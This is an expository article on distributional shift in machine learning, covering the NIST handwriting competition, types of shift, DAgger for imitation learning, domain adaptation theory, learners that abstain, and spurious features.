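# Distributional shift across machine learning: causes, evidence and remedies

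## What distributional shift is, and how imitation learning is a special case

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. More exactly, the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs differs, which means that how often each kind of input occurs has changed, or which output is correct for it, or both. Nearly every deployed model is subject to some shift, because its training data come from particular people, places and years, and its users come later and often from elsewhere. The model then usually makes more errors than its developers measured, though how many more varies widely.

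A 1992 handwriting-recognition competition is an early and well-documented example. The US Census Bureau wanted machines that could read census forms, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how good such machines were. It sent each entrant a disc of labelled handwritten characters for training and later a second, unlabelled disc for the test. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many entrants had measured error rates below 1% on digits they held back from the training disc, but did much worse on the test disc. The reason, which NIST disclosed afterwards, was that Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) reported in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* that only about half of the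 systems read more than 95% of the test digits correctly, while a human reader read about 98.5% correctly.

NIST then trained one simple classifier on 450 writers from each group in turn and tested it on other writers from both groups.

| Writers of the training digits | Error on employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

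The top row reproduces the rise in error that surprised the entrants, about five points. In the bottom row, even a classifier trained on students' handwriting misread 3.8% of students' digits, so roughly two of the five points reflect harder handwriting and the other three come from training on the wrong population. Kodak reduced its test error from 4.7% to 4.1% by adding sevens with a crossbar, which the students used far more often, to its training data.

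The evidence that the writers themselves were the cause is weaker than later retellings suggest. NIST had used different programs to cut the characters out of the two sets of forms. The older program, used on the employees' forms, often failed on touching or overlapping characters and yielded 9% fewer digits, so the hardest examples may have dropped out of that set before training. Capital letters also showed a different pattern from digits. Each group's capitals were the better training set for recognizing that group's own writing, and neither set was more useful overall. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet proved that the writers were the cause.

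LeCun and his co-workers removed the shift by mixing the two sources. They put 250 of the students into a new training set and the other 250 into a new test set, then filled each up to 60,000 digits with employees' writing. The resulting dataset, MNIST ("modified NIST"), became a standard benchmark, but its official test set kept only 10,000 of the 60,000 digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the 50,000 missing test digits. A neural network with 0.82% error on the official test digits had 1.08% on the recovered ones, a much smaller gap than the one between employees and students. Mixing the sources made comparisons between classifiers fairer, but it didn't show developers how a classifier would cope with a third group of writers.

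### The assumption behind a test score

Supervised learning fits a function f to labelled examples, each pairing an input x with its correct output y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the f with the lowest average loss on the training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss L measures how wrong an output is. Users care about the expected loss on future examples, which developers estimate by averaging the loss on labelled examples held out of training.

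The estimate rests on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The source distribution generates the training data, and the target distribution generates the data met in use. As Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, the held-out average is an unbiased estimate of loss in deployment so long as the two distributions are the same. Each held-out example is a draw from the source, and f did not depend on it, so the average over many such draws converges to the expected loss under the source. If a pair (x, y) has probability p(x, y) under the source and q(x, y) under the target, the expected loss changes by Σ [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] L(f(x), y) from source to target, and held-out source data carry no information about q.

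A bigger test set from the same source does not help with distributional shift. Yadav and Bottou calculate that an error rate of about 1% on 10,000 digits has a margin of plus or minus 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin covers only random sampling error. Testing on ten million more digits from census employees would shrink it to almost nothing, but would not change the gap between employees and students.

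Developers also use held-out scores to choose between models, and LeCun and colleagues thought the damage to this use was the more serious problem. Their methods matched a classifier's capacity (roughly, its number of free parameters) to the quantity and complexity of the training data. They could no longer rely on that tuning when the test data came from a different distribution.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

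The joint distribution P(x, y) factors as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). These correspond to drawing an input and then its correct output, or drawing a class and then an input that belongs to it. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian should get the same label at night as during the day, so P(y|x) has not changed. The shift would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every x, but real models tend to learn it well where training examples were plentiful and badly where they were scarce. Suppose a model errs on 1% of day images and 20% of night images.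 If night images go from 5% of the total to 50%, its average error rises from about 2% to 10.5%, with no change in the model. The problem is worse if the training data contained no night images, because they then lie outside the support of the source distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good answers there.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. The classes become more or less common, but members of each class look as they did before. Disease prevalence is the usual example. Suppose a medical test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who don't). Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where half have the disease, it flags 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones, so its precision, the share of positive results that are right,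 is 90%. If the same test is used to screen 1,000 people of whom 5% have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 sick people and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Precision drops to 45 out of 140, about 32%, so a doctor who had learned at the clinic to trust a positive result would be wrong about two times in three. Accuracy is 90% in both places, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct for this. At the clinic, the odds of disease after a positive result were 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the new odds of disease before the test, 5 to 95, gives odds of 0.47, which is the same 32% probability. Under label shift, the probability of a label given an input changes, as it did here when the probability of disease after a positive result fell from 90% to 32%. Covariate shift rules out such a change, so a correction that assumes one type of shift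 can do harm under the other.

Shift can also lower the error rate. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) assembled handwritten digits from the NIST collection into US ZIP codes. The most common digits in these codes are 0, 3, 4 and 5, whereas in the MNIST test set they are 1, 2, 7 and 9. A standard classifier with 2.07% error on single MNIST digits would be expected to misread 9.9% of five-digit codes if its errors were independent (1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵), but it misread 7.0%. Wagstaff thinks the changed digit frequencies probably contributed. The codes also draw on more writers than MNIST's test set does, and a single writer supplies all five digits of a code, so errors may be concentrated in fewer codes.

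Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and fail as renewable energy spreads. Once a street has rooftop solar panels, it draws less power from the grid on an equally hot afternoon. More data from before the panels would only make the model's estimate of the old relation more precise. Terminology varies, and the paper also calls concept shift "semantic shift". It includes the arrival of new classes, such as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox.

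Real cases rarely fit just one type. NIST's form asked every writer for 13 copies of each digit, so class frequencies should have been nearly the same for employees and students, making label shift unlikely. Crossed sevens look like covariate shift, since a seven with a bar is a seven whoever writes it. But the students' digits also included some very ambiguous shapes. If one of these shapes nearly always meant a 4 when an employee wrote it, but could mean a 4 or a 9 when a student did, then P(y|x) had changed too.

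### When the learner's own mistakes cause the shift

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to act as an expert would. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a classifier from the states an expert passes through to the actions the expert takes in them. The i.i.d. assumption fails as soon as the policy takes over, because its actions affect which states come next. For example, a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane provides no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If a policy trained on this driver's data drifts slightly to the right, it reaches states that were missing from the data, makes more mistakes there, and drifts further.

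Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic analysis in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability e per step on the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps with a loss between 0 and 1 at each, then the clone's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most eT². The bound grows with the square of T because, in the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake. That mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability about e at each, and can add loss on up to T steps.

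Some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite the example of predicting a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes when the predictor uses its own earlier outputs, compared with 0.1 if it always received the correct previous output.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the missing examples from the expert. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's own runs. The policy acts, and the algorithm records the states it reaches, including bad ones. The expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the policy that did best in validation.

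DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most uTe plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is of order eT. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, eT² is 10 and eT is 0.1, on a scale where the worst possible run has a total cost of 100.

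That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. It leaves out u and the added constant, and e has a slightly different meaning in DAgger's bound, where it is the error of the best available policy on the states the learners reached. Those states may be harder than the expert's. If the learner can't recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The proof also makes the common assumption that the training method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

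The experiments show the mechanism. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, a policy that learned only from a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. A policy trained with DAgger, using one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from well back, so the data had no examples of getting free from right beside one. Both experiments used simple linear models, and the size of the gains may not carry over to other systems. In a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, only the most recent of the earlier guesses fed into the next, and DAgger raised character accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

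The same cascade appears outside control problems. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it in multi-step forecasting, where a model's predictions become its next inputs. Adding data the way DAgger does also helps there.

### Shift from outside the learner

Of the three types, the imitation problem is covariate shift, because the expert's choice in a given state stays the same and only the frequency of the states changes. (Causal confusion, in which a clone relies on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's actions, is an additional problem.) This shift is unusually manageable because the learner causes it, so a learner that makes fewer mistakes reaches fewer unfamiliar states. In most other applications, the shift has an outside cause and would occur however accurate the model was.

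Some distributional shift comes from selection bias in collecting the training data. NIST's employee forms came from the 2,100 of 3,400 field workers who returned them, and the segmentation program then discarded digits it could not separate. If s is the event that an example enters the dataset, Bayes' rule gives P(y|x, s) = P(y|x) × P(s|x, y)/P(s|x). If selection depends only on the input, the last fraction is 1 and the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on the class, as when a study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, the dataset can show a relation between input and output that does not hold in the population, and the model faces concept shift as soon as it is deployed.

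Other sources act later:

- Time changes the data even if nobody touches the system: Thomas and colleagues found that the length, topics and wording of web text drift from year to year.
- Place matters too, and Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector for European roads that meets a Chinese sign.
- Equipment wears out or gets replaced, so that a camera starts to blur or a new sensor reports in different units.
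- Procedures change, for instance when a hospital begins to scan every patient on admission instead of only those a doctor is worried about.
- New users bring habits that the training data lacked, as the students did with their crossed sevens.
- Attackers look for inputs that a model gets wrong, and a spammer whose messages stop arriving will reword them.
- A model can also alter its own future data, as when a bank's scoring model decides who gets a loan and therefore whose repayments the bank will ever see.

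DAgger's remedy is hard to apply in these settings because it needs an expert who can supply the correct output for any input. A human player can say which way to steer at any point on the track, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital could check a model's reading of a scan with a biopsy, but it will not biopsy every patient. Developers therefore often have inputs from the target distribution long before they have the correct outputs, and before launch they may have neither.

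## What can be proved about learning under shift

Domain adaptation is the task of building a good target classifier from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. With these data, a developer can measure how often a classifier errs on the source and how much the two sets of inputs differ. Much of the theory concerns what else must be true for those two measurements to bound the target error.

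### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard answer for classifiers with two possible outputs. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from. Then for every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ dist + λ.

Here dist is the HΔH distance between the source and target input distributions, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

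Any two classifiers in H have some probability of disagreeing on a source input and some probability of disagreeing on a target input. The HΔH distance is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities for any pair. For example, H might contain two detectors of the digit 7 that disagree on sevens with a crossbar and agree on everything else. If crossed sevens make up 1% of the census employees' digits and 4% of the students', half the distance is at least 0.03. A change in the inputs does not increase the distance if it leaves every pair's probability of disagreeing the same.

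Developers can estimate this distance without any target labels. They mark source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, then look for the pair of classifiers in H whose disagreements best separate the two groups. If no pair does better than chance, the estimate is 0. If a pair separates the groups perfectly, the estimate is 2, and the bound is useless because ½ dist is already 1. Finite samples add a margin that grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the published margin at 95% confidence is about 0.20, so even if the distributions were identical, the bound on target error would be about 20 percentage points above the source error.

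λ is harder to pin down. Any class that contains the classifier NIST trained on students' digits has a λ of at most about 7.3%, because that classifier misread 3.5% of employees' digits and 3.8% of students'. (It had ten possible outputs, but the argument for the bound works for any number.) NIST needed labels from both groups to find this out. A developer without target labels has to judge whether λ is likely to be small. For a spam filter that moves to a new user, Ben-David and colleagues thought this reasonable, since people generally agree on what is spam.

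The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Wherever h errs on a target input, either h* errs too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most ½ dist higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

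Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

With a few target labels, a developer can train on a weighted average of the target and source errors, with weights α and 1 − α. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ dist + λ). Raising α reduces the harm from shift, while lowering it reduces random error by making more use of the plentiful source data.

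### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift can't replace either a small distance or a small λ, even though it means that the correct output for a given input never changes.

Their main example uses N target points and N source points, alternating in a row that begins with a target point. Source inputs are drawn uniformly from the source points, which all have label 0, and target inputs from the target points, which all have label 1. H consists of thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both distributions, so a single labelling rule covers them.

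Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cuts. Any unbroken run of alternating points contains equal numbers of source and target points, or one more of one kind, so the two probabilities of disagreement differ by at most 1/N and the distance is 2/N. As for λ, a threshold with j source points to the left of its cut gets those j wrong. It can have at most j + 1 target points on that side, and it gets the other N − j − 1 wrong. The combined error is therefore at least (N − 1)/N, which makes λ equal to 1 − 1/N. (The paper's own constants are looser.)

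At N = 100, the classifier that always outputs 0 has a source error of 0, and the bound on its target error is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. Its actual target error is also 1, so no smaller bound would hold in this case.

An algorithm that also studied the target inputs would do no better. Suppose a second world has the same points, but with label 0 on the target points. The learner receives exactly the same data in both worlds. Its prediction for each target point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The general theorem is that for every learner and any number of examples, some labelling consistent with covariate shift gives a target error of at least 0.5 with probability at least one half. This holds however small the distance is.

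A companion theorem covers the case of small λ and large distance. Let source inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and let all target inputs lie above 0.95. If the target label is 1, the classifier that always outputs 1 misclassifies 10% of the source and none of the target. If the target label is 0, a cut at 0.85, with 1 below and 0 above, misclassifies 5% of the source and none of the target. λ is therefore at most 0.10 in both cases, and again the learner can't tell them apart. The proof alternates source and target points above 0.95 so that covariate shift holds in both cases. Ordinary training chooses the cut at 0.85, which gets every target input wrong in the first case and right in the second. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target inputs reverses the two results.

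Researchers often also require that the source distribution give nonzero probability to every target input. Learning is then no longer strictly impossible, but the requirement may not help in practice, because the probability can be so low that a training set of realistic size contains almost none of those inputs. The covariate shift assumption is useful when the same inputs recur many times, as they might on a form with a few tick boxes, because the label of each input can then be learned separately. It is less useful for photographs or free text, where hardly any input occurs twice.

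### Features that look alike in both domains

Developers can estimate the distance but not λ, so one popular approach is to reduce the distance. They train a network to turn inputs into features that have the same distribution in source and target, while keeping the source error low. Domain-adversarial training does this with a second network trained to distinguish the two domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a smaller distance is not enough if no classifier does well on both samples. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that aligning the features can itself leave no classifier that does well on both.

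In their counterexample, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on every input from both domains, so λ is 0 if H contains such intervals. The aligned feature is x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. It is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no test on it could tell them apart. But a feature of 0.8 has label 1 if it came from the source and label 0 if it came from the target. The same conflict occurs at every other value, so the source and target errors of any classifier that uses this feature add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target input wrong. Alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, but a developer without target labels would see only a distance of 0 and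 a source error of 0, which both look encouraging.

That example depends on an unlucky choice of feature, but label shift causes trouble for every choice. Consider again the disease that half of a clinic's patients have but only 5% of the general population. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them flags the same share r of people in both. Its error is at least the difference between r and 0.5 at the clinic and between r and 0.05 in the population, so the two errors add up to at least 0.45. The inequality that Zhao and colleagues proved gives a lower bound of only about 0.10 here, but it also covers features that are only partly aligned.

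Domain-adversarial training was tested on four pairings of the digit datasets MNIST, USPS (digits from mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), which differ in label frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory would predict this fall, but the datasets differ in much more than label frequencies, so the experiment doesn't establish that label frequencies caused it.

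Zhao and colleagues also proposed a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source's labelling rule and the target's. In the example of the alternating points, this difference is ambiguous because the source data don't determine how the source's rule would label the target points. The difference is 0 if one alternating rule covers both distributions, but 1 if the source's rule is "always 0" and the target's is "always 1". The first choice would limit the target error of the all-zero classifier to 0.01, when it is actually 1. The bound therefore needs a class H rich enough to contain the labelling rule, and for such a class the distance is no longer small.

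*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) identifies the general problem that this measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values wherever the two supports differ. Its alternative uses optimal transport, the way of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs. It then compares the labels within each pair. On the alternating points, this correctly gives a concept shift of 1. The method needs labels from both domains, so it can measure a shift that has already occurred but can't certify a model in advance.

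### Learners that may refuse

Since no learner can succeed on every target, some theorists let the learner decline to output a classifier. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) define one such model, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects the target data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the target must be at most ε. It must accept when the source and target distributions are the same, which rules out a learner that always rejects. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

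This basic version assumes that some function in the class labels both distributions without error, so that λ is 0. The more general agnostic version drops this assumption and allows a target error of up to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. λ is still unknown, and on the alternating points a learner could accept and meet this guarantee with a target error of nearly 1. Acceptance therefore means that the change in the inputs does little harm, provided one classifier in the class would do well on both distributions.

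Computing the HΔH distance, in order to reject when it is large, takes exponential time in general, even for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary). TDS learners compare simpler statistics instead. For many classes, each function f lies between two low-degree "sandwiching" polynomials, and the average gap between them is small on the source. These polynomials bound f on every input, so the bounds hold on the target too, whatever the target distribution is. The learner first trains a classifier h. It then takes every product of a few input features and compares its average on source and target, both over all inputs and over those that h labels 1. If all these averages nearly match, the gap between the polynomials must also be small on the target, and h must disagree with f about as often there as on the source.

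A less drastic option, called PQ learning, is to refuse individual inputs. Alongside h, the learner outputs a selector that decides which inputs h answers. The selector may refuse only a small share η of source inputs, and h must rarely give a wrong answer on target inputs. There is no limit on the share of target inputs the selector refuses, so it may refuse all of them if the target lies wholly outside the source's support.

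*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) greatly enlarged the range of classes with efficient PQ learners. Its algorithm trains a classifier h, then looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the inputs that h assigns one of the two labels is much larger on the target than on the source. It refuses the inputs on which this polynomial exceeds a cutoff, and repeats until it finds no such polynomial. Each round removes far more of the target than of the source.

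The algorithm requires only that target averages not exceed source averages by more than a certain factor. Requiring them to match would be too strict. Suppose source inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. A classifier that outputs 1 for positive inputs does so half the time on the source and always on the target. Yet every target input falls within the range the learner has seen, so a good selector should accept nearly all of them.

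The table gives running times for d input features, with the permitted error and refusal rates held constant. A polynomial threshold function outputs 1 where a polynomial of the features is positive. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache)". Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian, or bell curve.

| Function class | Source inputs | Earlier running time | New running time |
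|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform random bits | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| Polynomial threshold functions of any constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave | no algorithm | polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform random bits | about d^√s | d^O(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and constant depth | Uniform random bits | about d^√s, formulas only | d^polylog(s) |

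These are growth rates, so the improvement may appear only for large problems. At s = 1,000, √s is about 32 and the square of log₂ s is about 100, so the table doesn't show that the new algorithm is faster on formulas of that size. The guarantee also weakens quickly when no function in the class fits perfectly, because part of the error is divided by η. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if the best classifier on the source and the classifier that achieves λ each err on 1% of the source, and the selector may refuse 5% of source inputs (η = 0.05), the bound on wrong answers is (0.01 + 0.01)/0.05, or 40%, plus smaller terms.

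Every row of the table assumes that the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. Klivans and colleagues showed that some such assumption is necessary, because without one, TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard. When a TDS learner rejects, it has detected a difference between source and target samples, and repeated detections can divide the input space into regions to accept and regions to refuse. PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be hard, so TDS learning of halfspaces is hard too. An efficient algorithm for it would also learn DNF formulas efficiently from arbitrary data, a long-standing open problem that most theorists believe is intractable.

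The same paper avoids this obstacle by letting the learner request the correct labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target data. The learner can then learn halfspaces efficiently for any source distribution.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. These algorithms predict numbers instead of classes. They place no conditions on the target inputs and only a mild one on the size of the target's outputs. If the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition, the running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, an older type of artificial neuron. For more general networks, the running time grows exponentially, with an exponent of roughly k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer,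 t is the depth and ε is the permitted excess error. For 100 neurons, depth 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 20,000, ignoring constants, and modern networks are far larger.

In the agnostic version, an accepted classifier may have a target error of up to λ + opt + ε. When there is no shift, λ is twice opt, so the limit is three times the best achievable error, plus ε. If the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs, the guarantee is 15% plus ε, whereas ordinary learning theory gives 5% plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) strengthens the guarantee by removing the extra opt, which reduces the 15% to 10%.

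The new requirement, "shift multiaccuracy", is that for every function f in the class, the classifier h disagrees with f on the target at most as often as f errs on the source, plus ε. This can be checked without target labels. The requirement covers the function that achieves λ. On the target, h errs only where that function errs or where the two disagree, and they disagree at a rate of at most the function's source error plus ε. The target error of h is therefore at most the function's target error plus its source error plus ε, which equals λ + ε.

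Stavropoulos also showed that this form of TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, any algorithm that uses the data only through averages takes at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, and the best known algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²). The number of examples needed depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels.

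### How many training domains are enough

Before launch, a developer may have data from several domains, such as a group of hospitals, but no inputs from the target domain, even unlabelled ones. The developer then needs a classifier that works at a hospital nobody has sampled. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) studied this problem in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* for domains drawn at random from a larger population. They assume that at least one classifier in H has an error below a limit τ, by a margin α, in every domain. The learner must find a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a small share γ of domains.

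The number of domains it needs is roughly G/γ, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where G is what Dwork and her co-authors call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest group of domains such that, however one divides the group into two parts, H contains a classifier with error below τ − α throughout the first part and above τ throughout the second. Good performance in some of these domains therefore gives no information about performance in the others. If all domains are very similar, G is 1. G is never more than a constant times V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of H, so any class that is learnable in one domain is also learnable in this setting.

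If G is 3 and the developer will accept failure at 5% of hospitals, the formula gives about 60 hospitals. Including more patients from each hospital would not make up for including fewer hospitals. If a model fails at 5% of hospitals, a random sample of three will miss all of those hospitals 86% of the time, while a sample of 60 will miss them all less than 5% of the time.

The training method matters as well as the number of training domains. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error, which can hide poor performance in some domains. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 0.25, even though it is no better than a coin flip in half the domains. The algorithm in the proof instead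 picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training domain, which here is the first.

Dwork and her co-authors proved a nearly matching lower bound, though for a slightly stricter error limit and sometimes only after adding a few artificial domains. G is also hard to compute for a real class, so the formula shows what the answer depends on but seldom gives a number for a particular project. Hospitals that share data are also rarely a random sample. They tend to be large, well-funded research centers, while the patients who might gain most live elsewhere.

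*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, October 2026) drops the assumption of random sampling and lets an adversary choose all the domains, including the new one. No learner can then guarantee a low error in the new domain, since the known domains might all be identical and the new one quite different. Instead, the learner has to do about as well in the new domain as the worst classifier in H that has a low error in all k known domains. This guarantee is strong only if the known domains rule out the classifiers that would fail in the new one.

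The number of labelled examples needed to meet this standard is proportional to kV. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in up to a share γ of the known domains, the number is proportional to V/γ and no longer depends on k, because the learner can collect data from a random subset of the domains. With γ at 1%, this doesn't reduce the data needed for 100 hospitals, but it reduces the data needed for 1,000 hospitals about tenfold. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the worst classifier in a larger group may be worse. In the earlier setting with random domains, the same idea reduces the number of patients needed but not the number of hospitals.

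*Rural Readiness* also shows that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new domain does not reduce the need for source data. The sample begins to help only when it is nearly large enough to train a classifier by itself, which takes on the order of V/ε² examples. This is compatible with the 2010 result on mixing source and target labels, because that result is useful when the distance and λ are small, whereas *Rural Readiness* makes no assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

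### Worst cases and ordinary cases

In an impossibility proof, the learner is fixed first and the labels are then chosen to defeat it. Labels for data from cameras and hospitals are not chosen this way. In the alternating example, the correct output flips between neighboring points exactly as the data change from target to source, which would be a strange coincidence in a real application. Ben-David and colleagues wrote in the impossibility paper that adaptation clearly works in practice, and that the challenge was to find assumptions that a specialist in the subject could judge and that would support a proof. The theorems show that a developer without target labels needs some such assumption, but they do not show how often models fail.

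Upper bounds tend to overestimate the target error because they must hold even in the worst case. NIST's classifier trained on employees' digits had a source error of 1.7%. Adding 7.3% for λ brings the bound to 9.0%, even before accounting for the distance between the two groups, but the classifier misread only 6.8% of the students' digits. In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the source also tend to be more accurate on the target, but the theorems do not predict this pattern.

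The 2010 bound also cannot help anyone choose between models with the same source error, because its distance and λ depend only on the class H and the two distributions, and so are the same for every classifier in H. Suppose one detector of sevens relies on the shape of the strokes and another on the shade of the paper, which happened to correlate with sevens in the training data. If their source errors are equal, so are their bounds, although only the second will fail when the paper changes.

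## Controlled experiments on why models rely on unstable features

The detector of sevens that relied on the shade of the paper was using a spurious feature, one that predicts the output in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that do this to Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. Researchers also call reliance on spurious features shortcut learning. To study its causes, they build datasets in which they can vary how closely a spurious feature follows the correct output while holding everything else fixed.

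### Why training rewards a spurious feature

Ordinary training (ERM) favors any feature that lowers the average training error, whether or not the feature is stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can tell the two apart by the color of the landscape, and it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

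Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95% of images. A classifier that uses only the background will be 95% accurate on both the training set and held-out images. Its accuracy falls to 50% on images where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and to 5% where only 5% of backgrounds match.

A classifier that can see the bird still does better on the source distribution if it also uses the background. Suppose a bird is partly hidden and stands on land. Its visible outline favors "waterbird" by 4 to 1, while the background favors "landbird" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the two clues are independent within each type of bird, the combined odds are 19 to 4 for "landbird", and that answer is right for 83% of such images. Once the background is no longer correlated with the type of bird, only the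 outline is informative, and "landbird" is wrong for 80% of such images.

Networks also favor features that are easy to learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated an earlier test of this by Shah and colleagues. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. In the training data the two halves always agreed, so either one gave the right answer every time. The correct output in the test was the vehicle, and some test images paired it with the wrong digit. The network scored 0% on its worst combination of digit and vehicle, because it had relied entirely on the digit. The two halves were equally good predictors, so the preference must come from how hard each is to learn. (A weighted sum of pixels is enough to tell a 0 from a 1.)

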